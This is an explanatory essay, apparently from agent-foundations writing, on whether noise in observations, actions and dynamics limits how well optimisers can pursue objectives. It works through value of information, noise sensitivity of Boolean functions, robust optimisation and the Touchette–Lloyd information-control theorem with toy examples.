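# Whether random environments limit how strongly optimisers can pursue their objectives

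## What optimisers, noise and limits are, and the questions to ask

An optimiser is a system that selects actions to make outcomes score higher on some objective. Chess programs, thermostats and people looking for a cheap flat are all examples. Most environments contain noise, which is variation that the optimiser does not choose and cannot fully predict. Many people expect noise to limit even a very capable optimiser, since no amount of skill beats a fair roulette wheel. Information theory, control theory, statistics and agent foundations (the mathematical study of goal-directed systems) all have results on when this expectation is correct. The results can seem to conflict, mainly because they concern different quantities, several of which are called "limits".

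*Defining optimization*, a page of notes by agent-foundations researchers, acknowledges that the field has no accepted formal definition of an optimiser. One difficult case it discusses is a bottle cap, which confines water to a tiny part of the space it could otherwise occupy, though hardly anyone would call the cap an optimiser. A definition based on selecting actions excludes the cap, because it selects nothing, and excluding it matters little for the questions about noise.

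### The basic quantities

A small game illustrates each quantity. A prize worth 10 is equally likely to be in the left or right box, and a player may open one box.

- A *policy* is a rule that says which action to take given the observations so far. "Open the left box, whatever the clues" is a policy, and a blind one, because its action does not depend on the state of the environment.
- *Expected utility* is the average score of an outcome, weighted by probability. Opening the left box has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5.
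- *Entropy* is the average uncertainty about a random variable X, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x). The prize's position has an entropy of 1 bit; if the odds were 90 to 10 it would be 0.47 bits.
- *Mutual information* is the number of bits that knowing one variable tells about another, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y). A clue that is right 80% of the time leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the prize, so it carries 0.28 bits.
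- *KL divergence* measures how far a distribution p is from another distribution q, D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x)/q(x)]. Odds of 80 to 20 are 0.28 bits away from even odds.

The two figures of 0.28 agree for a reason: mutual information is the average KL divergence between what a player believes after the clue and what the player believed before it. (Papers that use natural logarithms count in nats, and one bit is about 0.69 nats.)

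### Optimisation measured in bits

In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky (2008) proposed measuring how strongly a system optimises by counting the outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, dividing by the number of possible outcomes, and taking the negative logarithm. If a default probability distribution replaces the plain count, the measure becomes −log₂ of the probability of doing at least this well by default. If that probability is 1/8, the score is −log₂(1/8) = 3 bits.

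Altair (2023), in *Draft: Introduction to optimization*, explains that each further bit of optimisation halves the share of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved. In his example of three coin flips, where more heads is better, three heads score 3 bits. Two heads score only 1 bit, because half of the eight possible sequences contain two or more heads.

In a noisy setting, luck alone can produce a high score on this measure. For example, the holder of the one winning ticket in ten million scores about 23 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) deals with this by averaging the score over all the outcomes that an action might produce. Even then, a continuous outcome that nobody influences scores 1.44 bits on average rather than zero. The score also depends on the default. A commenter on the same post observed that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in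 a desert, so the same taco can represent very different amounts of optimisation.

A more serious problem is that bits of this kind use only a ranking of outcomes. Suppose five outcomes rank from A (worst) to E (best), and a system must choose between a 30% chance of B with a 70% chance of D, and a 40% chance of A with a 60% chance of E. Altair pointed out in that discussion that the ranking cannot settle the choice, because the system needs numbers for how much better E is than D. Expected utility is therefore the more basic measure when actions have uncertain results. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tried to build utilities into the bit measure but did not find a satisfactory way. One attempt gave answers that depended heavily on the utility of the worst outcome, even when that outcome had no chance of occurring.

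KL divergence from the default distribution is another measure of optimisation pressure, the degree to which selection pushes outcomes away from what would happen anyway. A system that always lands in the best eighth of the default distribution, and keeps the relative odds within that eighth the same, is 3 bits away from the default. A system that does the same with the worst eighth is also 3 bits away, so the measure doesn't distinguish success from failure.

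### Where the noise enters

Noise can affect observations, actions or dynamics (the rules by which the world moves from one state to the next). For example, an archer can misjudge the distance, her arm can tremble as she shoots, and a gust can push the arrow in flight. In symbols, she sees o = s + v, where s is the true state and v is the observation error. The next state is s′ = f(s, a + n, w), where f is the dynamics, a is her intended action, n is the tremor and w is the wind.

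The research write-up *noisy environment regulate utility maximizers* treats noise in observations and noise in actions as mostly equivalent. That is reasonable for its model, in which an optimiser makes one choice and random flips corrupt it, but it seems too simple for judging a real system. If an archer misreads the distance to a target, a second, independent reading reduces the error. Such errors don't affect a blind policy, which ignores observations. A tremor in the archer's arm harms blind and informed policies alike, and a second reading of the distance doesn't reduce it. Wind acts after the choice, and its harm depends on whether the optimiser can act again, as a guided missile can many times but an archer can't once the arrow is in flight.

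### Randomness, chaos and what an observer can find out

Some noise comes from events that no fact about the present determines, such as the moment of a radioactive decay on the usual reading of quantum mechanics. Other noise comes from deterministic chaos, in which tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially, as they do on a pinball table. A simple example is the rule that repeatedly doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole-number part. Each step doubles any error, so someone who knows the starting number to 20 binary digits can forecast about 20 steps and after that can do no better than a coin flip.

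Chaos and true randomness can look identical to an optimiser with fixed instruments, but a better instrument improves forecasts only of chaos. Measuring twenty more digits extends a forecast of the doubling rule by about twenty steps, while no number of digits is enough to predict when the decay will happen.

A more useful distinction for judging an optimiser's prospects is between uncertainty that more information would remove (*epistemic*) and uncertainty that would remain (*aleatoric*). *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates this with a coin flip and the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person who knows no Swahili gives even odds in both cases, but a dictionary would settle only the meaning of the word. A single coin can also involve both kinds of uncertainty. As *Dive into Deep Learning*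 (2021) explains, repeated tosses reveal how biased the coin is, but the next toss remains uncertain even when the bias is fully known.

However, the split between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty depends on the observer. Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, give the example of a die roll. The result is irreducibly random to an onlooker who measures nothing, but someone able to measure every relevant position and rotation could calculate it. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, had already defined uncertainty as epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it and aleatory if not. The observer's models matter as well as their instruments. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) notes that a model that tracks more hidden variables can explain variation that had looked like noise.

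An example in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) shows that even "more data" is ambiguous. A hidden bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and there are two places to look. Observations at place 0 are fair coin flips unrelated to the hidden bit, and an observation at place 1 reveals it. An observer who can look only at place 0 remains 1 bit uncertain even after a million observations, though a single look at place 1 would remove that uncertainty. Young concludes that whether uncertainty is reducible depends on both the uncertainty itself and the ways the observer can acquire data.

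So *irreducible uncertainty* has to mean the uncertainty that remains after a given optimiser has used all the information it can obtain, which depends on both the optimiser and the world. An optimiser's own estimate of this uncertainty is not very reliable. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2024) define a model's irreducible uncertainty as the entropy its predictions would settle at with unlimited data, and warn that the standard estimates from limited data can be badly wrong.

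### What better reasoning cannot supply

In the two-box example, every policy has an expected utility of 5 if the player gets no clue, whether that policy is to open the left box, open the right box or toss a coin. A superhuman reasoner therefore does no better than a child. If the player gets a clue that is correct 80% of the time, following it gives an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 = 8. A player with full knowledge can expect 10.

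These numbers are the *ceilings* of three different situations, a ceiling being the highest expected utility that any policy can reach with given observations and actions. Behind them is a general inequality. Let U(a, s) be the utility of action a in state s. Then

max over a of E[U(a, s)] ≤ E[max over a of U(a, s)].

On the left, the optimiser must pick the same action for every state, while on the right it learns the state before picking. The inequality holds because no action can score higher in a given state than the best action for that state. The average score of any single action, including the best one, is therefore at most the average of those best scores. With an imperfect clue about the state, the optimiser's average score falls in between, which gives 5 ≤ 8 ≤ 10.

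The difference between the two sides is the *value of perfect information*, here 10 − 5 = 5, and the imperfect clue is worth 8 − 5 = 3. University of Illinois' *ECE 307*, a lecture course on engineering decisions, describes the source of perfect information as a clairvoyant whose forecasts are always correct. According to *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems*, decision analysts have measured the value of information by the expected gain in money, the expected gain in utility and the most the decision maker should pay for it. Because the prizes here are already utilities, the expected gain in utility is the natural choice.

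Reasoning alone cannot close the gap, because it helps the optimiser choose an action but does not change the probabilities of the states given what the optimiser has seen. *Unsuccessful agents*, a companion page to *Defining optimization*, describes an agent that has plenty of senses but cannot detect anything relevant to its values, and so achieves nothing even if its algorithm is faultless.

An exception is information that an optimiser holds but has not worked out. If the clue arrives in cipher, a player who can break the cipher expects 8 and a player who cannot expects 5. The uncertainty in chess is almost entirely of this kind, because both players see the whole board but are unsure where the moves lead. Before concluding that intelligence cannot reduce some uncertainty, it is therefore worth asking whether the answer could be worked out from the available data.

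Removing a given amount of uncertainty also doesn't always add the same value. The 80% clue removes 28% of the player's one bit of uncertainty but provides 60% of the value that full information would add. If the left box instead held either 10 or 8, with equal probability, and the right box were always empty, the player would again have one bit of uncertainty, but removing it would be worth nothing because the left box is the better choice either way.

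### Three meanings of "limit"

The claim that noise limits optimisers may mean that it lowers the best performance any optimiser can achieve, that it narrows the gap between strong and weak optimisers, or that it increases the resources or time needed to reach the best performance. In most disputes on the subject, people confuse these claims, and they often use evidence for one to support another.

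Suppose that a strong player can break the cipher and a weak player cannot. Four versions of the game then come out as follows.

| Version of the game | Ceiling (strong player) | Weak player | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize always on the left, as both players know | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Prize at random, no clue | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Prize at random, clue in cipher, always right | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Prize at random, clue in cipher, right 80% of the time | 8 | 5 | 3 |

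Errors in the clue lower the ceiling from 10 to 8 and narrow the gap from 5 to 3, which is the pattern people usually have in mind. But from the top row to the bottom one, random placement and an unreliable clue together lower the ceiling and *widen* the gap from 0 to 3, because without uncertainty the strong player's skill made no difference. A random fine averaging 2 for every player would lower the ceiling without changing the gap.

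Noise in actions more often lowers both the ceiling and the gap. Random slips average each choice with its neighbours. As *noisy environment regulate utility maximizers* points out, this lowers the maximum and raises the minimum unless all choices were equally good to begin with. The gap also varies greatly between domains. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post described a scale with fair roulette at one end, where intelligence makes no difference, blackjack a little way along, and chess and Go at the far end.

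Noise can also slow learning, which is separate from lowering the ceiling. Suppose the game repeats, the prize is on the left 60% of the time, and the player sees where it was after each round. The ceiling is an average of 6 a round, but a newcomer who doesn't know which box is better averages 5 at first and has to learn. The typical error in the observed share of lefts shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of rounds. After 100 rounds it is 5 percentage points, which is small enough to make a 60% share fairly clear. A 51% share would take about 10,000 rounds to become as clear. The noise has not lowered the ceiling, but an optimiser with only fifty rounds to play might never learn enough to reach it.

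A small change in access can turn a ceiling into a limit that more observations can overcome. In Young's construction, an observer who can never look at place 1 has a ceiling. If one observation in a thousand falls there by chance, the observer's average remaining uncertainty halves about every 693 observations, and in the long run none remains. Young shows that the number of observations required is inversely proportional to the share that falls in place 1, so a very small share is hardly better than none for an observer who can make only a few observations.

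### The questions, in order

A person judging whether noise will hold a particular optimiser back can ask:

1. What does the noise do to the objective, that is, how much expected utility does the best possible policy lose when actions can go astray?
2. What can the optimiser observe, given that each bit of observation allows at most one extra bit of entropy reduction?
3. Can it correct errors faster than disturbances grow?
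4. Does the noise build up over distance and time, or does redundancy (copies, checks, averages) remove it?
5. How many trials and how much computation does it take to learn through the noise?
6. What does additional optimisation pressure gain when the system selects on a proxy score, a measured score that equals the true value plus error?
7. How large an advantage over its surroundings, weaker optimisers included, does a strong optimiser still have after all this?

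## How noise in actions lowers the best attainable result

When noise can change an optimiser's actions, the optimiser controls only which action it attempts. The expected utility it loses depends on how much lower the utility of a near miss is than that of the intended result.

The research write-up that treats noise in observations and actions as mostly equivalent gives a simple model of noisy actions. An action is a string of n bits, each +1 or −1, and every string x has a utility u(x). The bits could be the parts of one action or the votes of several sub-agents. The optimiser picks a string, and each bit is then independently replaced by a coin flip with probability e. The coin flip matches the intended bit half the time, so each bit ends up wrong with probability e/2. The examples below use e = 0.1, which makes each bit wrong 5% of the time.

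The optimiser should therefore maximise the smoothed utility

ū(x) = E[u(x after noise)],

and the ceiling is the largest value of ū. How far this falls below the largest value of u depends on the objective, and there is an exact formula for the effect.

### Splitting an objective into parities

For any set S of bit positions, the parity χ_S(x) is the product of the bits of x at those positions. It is +1 if an even number of those bits are −1, and −1 otherwise. The parity of the empty set is always 1. Deriving the formula for ū takes four steps.

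1. Every utility function is a weighted sum of parities, u(x) = Σ û(S) χ_S(x), where the weight û(S) is the average of u(x)χ_S(x) over all strings. This works because the product of two different parities is itself a parity of at least one bit, which averages zero over all strings.
2. After noise, a single bit keeps its intended value with probability 1 − e and is otherwise a coin flip, which averages zero. Its average value is therefore (1 − e)xᵢ.
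3. The noise hits each bit independently, so the average of a product of bits is the product of their averages: E[χ_S(x after noise)] = (1 − e)^|S| χ_S(x), where |S| is the number of bits in S.
4. Adding up the terms gives ū(x) = Σ û(S) (1 − e)^|S| χ_S(x).

Take an objective that equals 1 if two bits are both +1, and 0 otherwise. Its expansion is ¼ + ¼x₁ + ¼x₂ + ¼x₁x₂. At e = 0.1, an optimiser that aims for two +1s gets an expected value of ¼(1 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.81) = 0.9025. This equals 0.95 × 0.95, the chance that both bits come out +1.

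Noise shrinks each term by a factor that depends only on the number of bits in the term. Terms with many bits shrink most, and they correspond to the high frequencies of an ordinary Fourier transform. At e = 1, only the empty set's term remains, so every action has the same value.

### Three objectives with fifteen bits

Suppose an objective scores +1 or −1 according to the parity of all 15 bits. It consists of a single term, so noise multiplies the expected score of every string by 0.9¹⁵, or about 0.21. An optimiser that aims for +1 gets it only about 60% of the time. Any single wrong bit reverses the result, and the optimiser can't reduce this risk by choosing a different string.

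If only one of the 15 bits affects the score, the factor is 0.9 and the optimiser gets its target result 95% of the time.

If the result depends on the majority of 15 bits, an optimiser can aim to set them all to +1, and noise spoils the result only if it flips at least eight. *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (Sun, 2025) gives the formula for the probability that most of an odd number of independent inputs are wrong. For 15 inputs that are each wrong 5% of the time, this probability is about 1 in 5.5 million, so the noise barely lowers the best result the optimiser can attain.

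However, this depends on which winning string the optimiser picks. A string of eight +1s and seven −1s also has a majority of +1s, and without noise it scores as well as fifteen +1s. An optimiser that ignores the noise therefore has no reason to prefer either string. With noise, the string with seven −1s gives the wrong result 25% of the time, for an expected score of 0.5.

### What "noise sensitive" means

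In *Noise Sensitivity of Boolean Functions and Applications to Percolation*, Benjamini, Kalai and Schramm introduced a classification of objectives that seems to settle which ones noise will ruin. Garban and Steif (2011) give a set of lectures on it in *Noise sensitivity of Boolean functions and percolation*. The classification applies to a sequence of two-valued objectives fₙ whose inputs have more and more bits. Let x be a uniformly random string and x′ its noisy copy.

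- The sequence is *noise sensitive* if, for every fixed e above 0, E[fₙ(x)fₙ(x′)] − E[fₙ(x)]² tends to 0 as the number of bits grows. The intended result then carries almost no information about the actual one.
- The sequence is *noise stable* if a small enough e makes the probability that fₙ(x) ≠ fₙ(x′) as small as desired, for all n at once.

Single-bit and majority objectives are stable, while parity is sensitive. In the parity expansion, the *energy* at level m is the sum of û(S)² over all sets S of m bits. The covariance between the intended and the actual result is the sum over m ≥ 1 of energy(m) × (1 − e)^m, so noise does little damage at low levels and more at high ones. Stable objectives have most of their energy at low levels, while sensitive ones have it at high levels.

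The write-up tries to measure these energies for a toy bridge on a 3 × 5 grid. Each bit records whether a plank is present, and noise adds and removes planks at random. Each plank lowers utility, and the reward comes only if the planks connect left to right. The write-up estimates the energies by random sampling and checks the method on parity. Parity should have energy only at the highest level, but the estimates also show energy at levels 2, 4, 6 and 8.

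The author attributes the error to squaring the estimated weights. An estimate of a zero weight may be slightly positive or negative, but its square is never negative, so the errors add up instead of cancelling. A 15-bit objective, for example, has 6,435 weights at level 7. If it is a parity objective, a sample of 10,000 random strings would produce a false energy of about 0.64 at that level, compared with a true total of 1 over all levels. The author accepts that the bridge's figures are probably mostly sampling noise.

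A second method in the write-up measures the covariance at several noise levels and solves a set of linear equations for the energies. It is faster, but small errors in the covariances become large errors in the energies. The author used it to estimate that most of the energy of the *smoothed* bridge objective is at the lowest level, but called the estimate crude.

Exact calculation seems feasible for a problem this small, although the author thought otherwise. There are only 32,768 fifteen-bit strings, and a standard algorithm, the fast Walsh–Hadamard transform, finds every weight exactly with about half a million additions and subtractions. As it stands, the simulation is weak evidence about bridges, though the formulas behind it are sound.

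### Random strings and chosen strings

Noise sensitivity doesn't determine whether a noisy optimiser can achieve an objective, because the definition averages over random strings and an optimiser picks its string. The three 15-bit objectives show the difference between random and chosen strings. The middle column gives the average of f(x)f(x′) from a random start, which is 1 if noise never changes the result and 0 if the two results are unrelated.

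| Objective | Average from a random string | Expected score from the best string |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Single bit | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Majority | 0.77 | above 0.999999 |

*Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020) shows that, among objectives that give +1 and −1 equally often, those that depend on a single bit are the most stable on average. Majority is less stable on average, but it is far safer for an optimiser that can choose where to start.

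Iterated 3-majority is a more extreme case. It groups the bits in threes, takes the majority of each group, groups the results in threes, and repeats until one bit remains. Garban and Steif classify it as noise sensitive. For a random string, let c be the correlation between intended and actual values at one level. Three-way majority equals ½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − ½x₁x₂x₃, which has energy ¾ at level 1 and ¼ at level 3, so the correlation at the next level is ¾c + ¼c³. Starting from 0.90, the correlation falls to 0.86, then 0.80, and reaches 0.17 after ten levels.

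Now start from all +1s instead, with each bit wrong with probability p. A group gives the wrong result if two or three of its members are wrong, which has probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

Sun derives this for the three-way majority gate that von Neumann proposed for building reliable circuits from unreliable parts. An error of 0.05 falls to 0.007 after one level, 0.0002 after two, and less than one in ten million after three. The objective and the noise are the same as before, and only the starting string has changed.

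This is because three-quarters of random groups are split two to one, and one wrong bit can change the result of a split group. It can't change the result of a group of three +1s. Noise sensitivity does make search harder, though. For a noise sensitive objective, the smoothed score of a typical string is close to the overall average, a result Garban and Steif leave as an exercise. An optimiser that tries strings at random would therefore find that almost all of them have similar smoothed scores, even though an excellent string exists. To find that string, it needs some information about how the objective is built, or a longer search.

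An optimiser can still achieve iterated 3-majority under very heavy noise. According to *Volatility of Boolean functions* (Jonasson and Steif, 2015), the bias the bits need to sway the result shrinks by a third with each added level. If e = 0.9, the environment rerandomises nine bits in ten, and each bit is right only 55% of the time. With eight levels, which take 6,561 bits, the result is still wrong less than 0.1% of the time.

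A similar point applies to large bridges. Garban and Steif prove that when each edge of a large square grid is present with probability ½, whether a path crosses the grid is noise sensitive. But an optimiser free to lay every edge would have 95% of them in place after the noise. This is far above the 50% at which large grids become crossable, so the optimiser would almost always get a path across.

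The classification can also miss heavy losses. For example, an objective might equal 1 if all n bits are +1 and 0 otherwise. A long random string almost always scores 0 both before and after noise, and such nearly constant objectives count as both sensitive and stable. The optimiser does best by setting every bit to +1, but it then scores 1 with probability only 0.95ⁿ, which is 46% for 15 bits and 0.6% for 100.

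Dropping the high-frequency terms can give an approximation that is accurate on average but badly wrong at the optimum. The write-up suggests that one could do this, much as JPEG compression does, because noise makes those terms small. For the same objective at 15 bits, the smoothed value of all +1s is 0.46, but keeping only the terms with five bits or fewer gives an estimate of 0.09. Each dropped term is tiny, but at all +1s they have the same sign, so they add up to a large error.

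### Narrow and broad peaks

Many actions are settings on a continuous scale, such as an angle or a temperature. In the problem that *Efficient Robust Bayesian Optimization for Arbitrary Uncertain Inputs* (2023) describes, machining error or execution noise shifts the chosen setting before it takes effect, and the goal becomes the setting with the best expected result. Fröhlich, Klenske and colleagues (2020), in *Noisy-Input Entropy Search for Efficient Robust Bayesian Optimization*, write this goal as

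g(x) = E[f(x + ξ)],

where f is the original objective and ξ is random noise, usually Gaussian with standard deviation σ. If f is a sum of cosine waves, the noise multiplies a wave of frequency ω by exp(−ω²σ²/2). This is the continuous counterpart of (1 − e)^|S|, and here too the finest detail shrinks most.

If the noise in an action is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, aiming at the centre of a bell-shaped peak of height h and width w (measured as a standard deviation) gives an average result of h × w/√(w² + σ²). If an optimiser can aim at either of two well-separated peaks and σ = 0.5, its best average result is approximately the larger of the values this formula gives for the two peaks.

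| Peak | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Height 10, width 0.1 | 10 | 2.0 |
| Height 6, width 2 | 6 | 5.8 |

Noise changes both the best target and the result of aiming at it. The broad peak becomes the better target once σ exceeds about 0.13, slightly more than the width of the narrow peak. The best attainable result falls from 10 to 5.8, but an optimiser that ignores the noise still aims at the narrow peak and gets 2.0. Of the 8 points it loses, 4.2 are unavoidable and 3.8 come from its choice of target.

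*Robust Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization Under Input Noise* (2022) gives an example in which one design beats another without noise but can do worse when noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 disturbs both. The paper warns that solutions found without accounting for such noise can be catastrophic when implemented.

As in the two-box game, the gap between optimisers can narrow or widen. If a strong optimiser can find both peaks and a weak one can find only the broad peak, the strong one scores 4 points more without noise and the same with it. If both can find either peak but only one takes the noise into account, they tie without noise and are 3.8 points apart with it.

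Taking noise into account requires knowledge, however. Fröhlich and colleagues assume that the optimiser already knows the size of the noise. Their method can't observe g directly either, and has to work it out from a model of f. (Errors in *measured scores* are a separate problem, since they leave the true value of each setting unchanged.)

A peak that is broad in every dimension may still lose much of its height to noise when there are many dimensions. If a bell-shaped peak has width 2 in each of 15 dimensions, with independent noise of 0.5 in each, the factor of 0.97 applies 15 times, and the optimiser keeps only 63% of the peak's height.

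### Which objectives lose most

Noise in actions lowers the best attainable result most when many parts must all be exactly right. If 100 parts must all work, each can fail no more than about 0.1% of the time to keep 90% of the noiseless value. An objective based on parity is just as fragile because it depends on every bit.

Noise lowers the score much less when the objective gives partial credit. If one wrong bit never lowers the score by more than L, whatever the other bits are, aiming at the noiseless optimum loses at most L × n × e/2 on average. For a score equal to the share of 15 switches in the right position, L is 1/15 and the loss is 5%.

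Noise lowers the best attainable utility only a little when a plan has room for spare parts and each spare subtracts little utility. To see the trade-off in the toy bridge, suppose a crossing adds 10 to utility, each planned plank subtracts 0.2, and planks connect only along their edges. Three plans then have roughly the following expected utilities.

| Plan | Without noise | With e = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
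| One row (5 planks) | 9.0 | 6.7 |
| Two adjacent rows (10 planks) | 8.0 | 7.7 |
| All three rows (15 planks) | 7.0 | 7.0 |

A second row is worth buying only when there is noise, because the crossing then survives a gap in one row. Even with noise, a third row costs more than it adds. Switching from one row to two recovers 1 of the 2.3 points that the single-row plan loses to noise.

All these figures apply to bits that flip independently. If a single fault reversed all 15 bits together 5% of the time, the majority objective would fall from nearly 1 to 0.9, while parity would rise from 0.21 to 0.9 because there would be one possible fault instead of fifteen. The loss from noise therefore depends on the pattern of the errors as well as their rate.

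## How much control a given amount of information allows

Even an optimiser whose actions never go wrong is limited by what it can observe. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), Touchette and Lloyd proved a limit on how much observation can help an optimiser make the world more predictable.

### The Touchette–Lloyd theorem

Let X be the state before the optimiser acts, A the action, and X′ the state afterwards. The theorem is

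H(X) − H(X′) ≤ B + I(X;A).

The left side is the drop in entropy. B is the largest drop that any blind policy can achieve from any starting distribution, and I(X;A) is the mutual information between the state and the action. (Control engineers call blind policies *open-loop* and policies that respond to the state *closed-loop*.)

B measures how much more predictable the world becomes without any observation. A marble let go anywhere in a bowl ends up at the bottom, so letting go without looking removes all uncertainty about its position, and B is large. On a flat table, pushing the marble ten centimetres to the left moves every possible position by the same amount, so the uncertainty stays the same. If pushes like this are the only actions, B is zero, and each bit of entropy reduction requires a bit of information.

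Touchette and Lloyd's simplest example is a state of one bit that the optimiser can either keep or flip. Neither action reduces entropy by itself, so B = 0. If 0 and 1 are equally likely and the optimiser sees the bit, it can flip every 1 and always end with 0, so one bit of information reduces entropy by one bit. Their *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004) extends the example to a sensor that makes errors. A sensor that is right 80% of the time provides 0.28 bits of information, like the clue in the two-box game. The optimiser then ends with 0 in 80% of cases, which leaves a final entropy of 0.72 bits. The reduction is 0.28 bits, again equal to the information the sensor provides.

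The 2004 paper also covers continuous states. Suppose a machine part's position is normally distributed around its target, the sensor's error is also normal, and both have a variance of 1. The reading then carries half a bit about the position. A controller that moves the part back by the full measured error replaces the original error with the sensor's error, so the variance stays at 1 and the entropy does not fall. Moving the part back by half the measured error reduces the variance to 0.5, which lowers the entropy by exactly half a bit.

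If the part's position is normally distributed and actions only shift the part, the theorem implies that each bit of information can at most halve the standard deviation of the error. Positioning the part a thousand times more precisely in one move therefore requires about ten bits.

### Why the theorem holds

The 2000 paper derives the theorem from the conservation of entropy in a closed system. The 2004 proof is more elementary and has five steps.

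1. By the definition of B, a blind policy that starts from any distribution leaves an entropy of at least H(X) − B. Choosing blindly at random between actions doesn't help, since the best single action does at least as well as any mixture.
2. Take a policy that responds to the state, and group its runs by the action it took. Within the group for action a, the action is always the same, so the policy behaves exactly like a blind policy that starts from the distribution p(x|a). Hence H(X′|A = a) ≥ H(X|A = a) − B.
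3. Averaging over actions gives H(X′|A) ≥ H(X|A) − B.
4. Knowing the action can't increase the average uncertainty about the result, so H(X′) ≥ H(X′|A).
5. Putting these together, H(X) − H(X′) ≤ B + H(X) − H(X|A), and H(X) − H(X|A) is I(X;A).

Step 4 of the proof also indicates that an optimiser wastes information whenever the final state still depends on which action it took. The controller that moves the part by the full measured error does this, because whenever the sensor reads too high, the controller takes a larger step and leaves the part too low. Moving the part by half the measured error removes the correlation between the step and the final position, which eliminates the waste.

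Other work has extended the theorem beyond one action and beyond entropy. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) reports analogous results for the physical entropy of systems under repeated feedback. It also describes how the number of signalling events in a cell limits how well the cell can control fluctuations in its numbers of molecules. According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), Delvenne and Sandberg extended the analysis to general convex cost functions, which include squared error.

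### A guessing game with five bits

A small game illustrates the effect of each extra observed bit. A computer picks one of the 32 five-bit strings at random, and a player enters a guess. If the guess matches, the computer outputs 00000. Otherwise it outputs the string it picked. The player wants the output to have as little entropy as possible.

A blind player should guess any string except 00000, such as 11111. The output is then 00000 with probability 2/32, never 11111, and each of the other 30 strings with probability 1/32. Its entropy is (2/32) × 4 + (30/32) × 5, or about 4.94 bits. A player who sees the first bit can copy it and fill in the rest with 1s. This strategy matches two of the 32 strings, and the output entropy falls to 4.85 bits. Each further bit the player sees doubles the number of strings they can match.

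In this game, B = 1. Suppose that the computer's string is equally likely to be 00000 or 11111. A blind guess of 11111 always produces 00000, which removes one bit of entropy. No blind guess can remove more, whatever the distribution of strings, because a guess merges at most two strings into one output.

| Bits seen | Output entropy | Drop from 5 bits | Limit from the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
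| 0 | 4.94 | 0.06 | 1 |
| 1 | 4.85 | 0.15 | 2 |
| 2 | 4.64 | 0.36 | 3 |
| 3 | 4.11 | 0.89 | 4 |
| 4 | 2.83 | 2.17 | 5 |
| 5 | 0 | 5.00 | 6 |

Seeing the first bit reduces entropy by only 0.09 bits more than guessing blind, while seeing the fifth reduces it by a further 2.83 bits. A single bit of information can therefore add much more than one bit of entropy reduction. Touchette and Lloyd's principle that one bit of information provides at most one extra bit of reduction applies to the total, measured from B.

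B is the best blind result from *any* starting distribution, and the theorem would fail if B were the best blind result from the actual one. Suppose that a wrong guess in the game makes the computer output a random string other than 00000, and that the computer's string is one of two known candidates with equal probability. A blind player guesses wrong half the time, so the output entropy rises from 1 bit to about 3.48. A player who has the one missing bit always guesses right and brings the entropy to zero. One bit of information therefore makes a difference of about 3.48 bits. The theorem still holds because B is 0 here, which is the blind player's result when the string is already certain. Touchette and Lloyd warn in their 2004 paper that B can't be calculated from the actual starting distribution alone.

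The theorem also provides a test for whether a system uses information. If a player in the original game reduces the entropy by 2.17 bits, its guesses must carry at least 1.17 bits about the computer's string. This is a weak bound for a player who sees four bits, but a better test gives a stronger one. If the computer picks only strings that end in 1, the same player always guesses right and removes 4 bits of entropy, so its guesses must carry at least 3 bits.

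### What the theorem leaves out

An outcome can have low entropy and still have low utility. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and a courier must choose between going out in rain gear, going out in light clothes, and staying at home. The delivery succeeds only if the courier goes out in the right clothes. A blind policy of always staying at home makes the outcome perfectly predictable, but the delivery always fails. Touchette and Lloyd acknowledge that controlling a system takes more than limiting its entropy, though they regard the ability to limit entropy as a prerequisite. That requirement is too strong for some goals, because someone shuffling cards wants the order of the deck to be as uncertain as possible.

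The theorem is also uninformative in the courier example. Staying at home removes the whole bit of uncertainty, so B is at least 1. A courier who checks the forecast and succeeds 99% of the time lowers the entropy by only 0.92 bits, which is less than B. The theorem therefore does not imply that this courier uses any information, although nobody could succeed so often without it.

Replacing entropy with expected utility doesn't help if the baseline can still choose its own starting distribution. Expected utility is an average over pairs of states and actions, and some pair has the highest gain. The baseline can start in that state with certainty and always take that action, so no policy can beat it, with or without information. A useful baseline for utility has to start from the same distribution as the optimiser, and the gain over that baseline is the value of the information.

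Information can also be too unreliable to change the best action. In the one-bit example, if the state is 0 in 90% of cases and the sensor is still right 80% of the time, the sensor's reading carries 0.10 bits about the state. But when the sensor reads 1, the state is still more likely to be 0 (69%), so the best policy is never to flip. An optimiser that flipped whenever the sensor read 1 would raise the entropy from 0.47 bits to 0.72 and end in the wrong state twice as often as one that did nothing.

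Noise in actions can also keep the optimiser below the theorem's limit. Suppose the optimiser sees the bit perfectly but its action goes wrong 10% of the time. The theorem allows a drop of 1 bit, but the optimiser achieves only 0.53 bits. In their 2004 paper, Touchette and Lloyd define the *control loss* as the smallest uncertainty about the result that any policy can leave when both the state and the action are known. They prove that it is at most the entropy of the noise in the action. In this example that entropy is 0.47 bits, and the optimiser falls short of the limit by the full amount.

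### Measuring progress towards a goal

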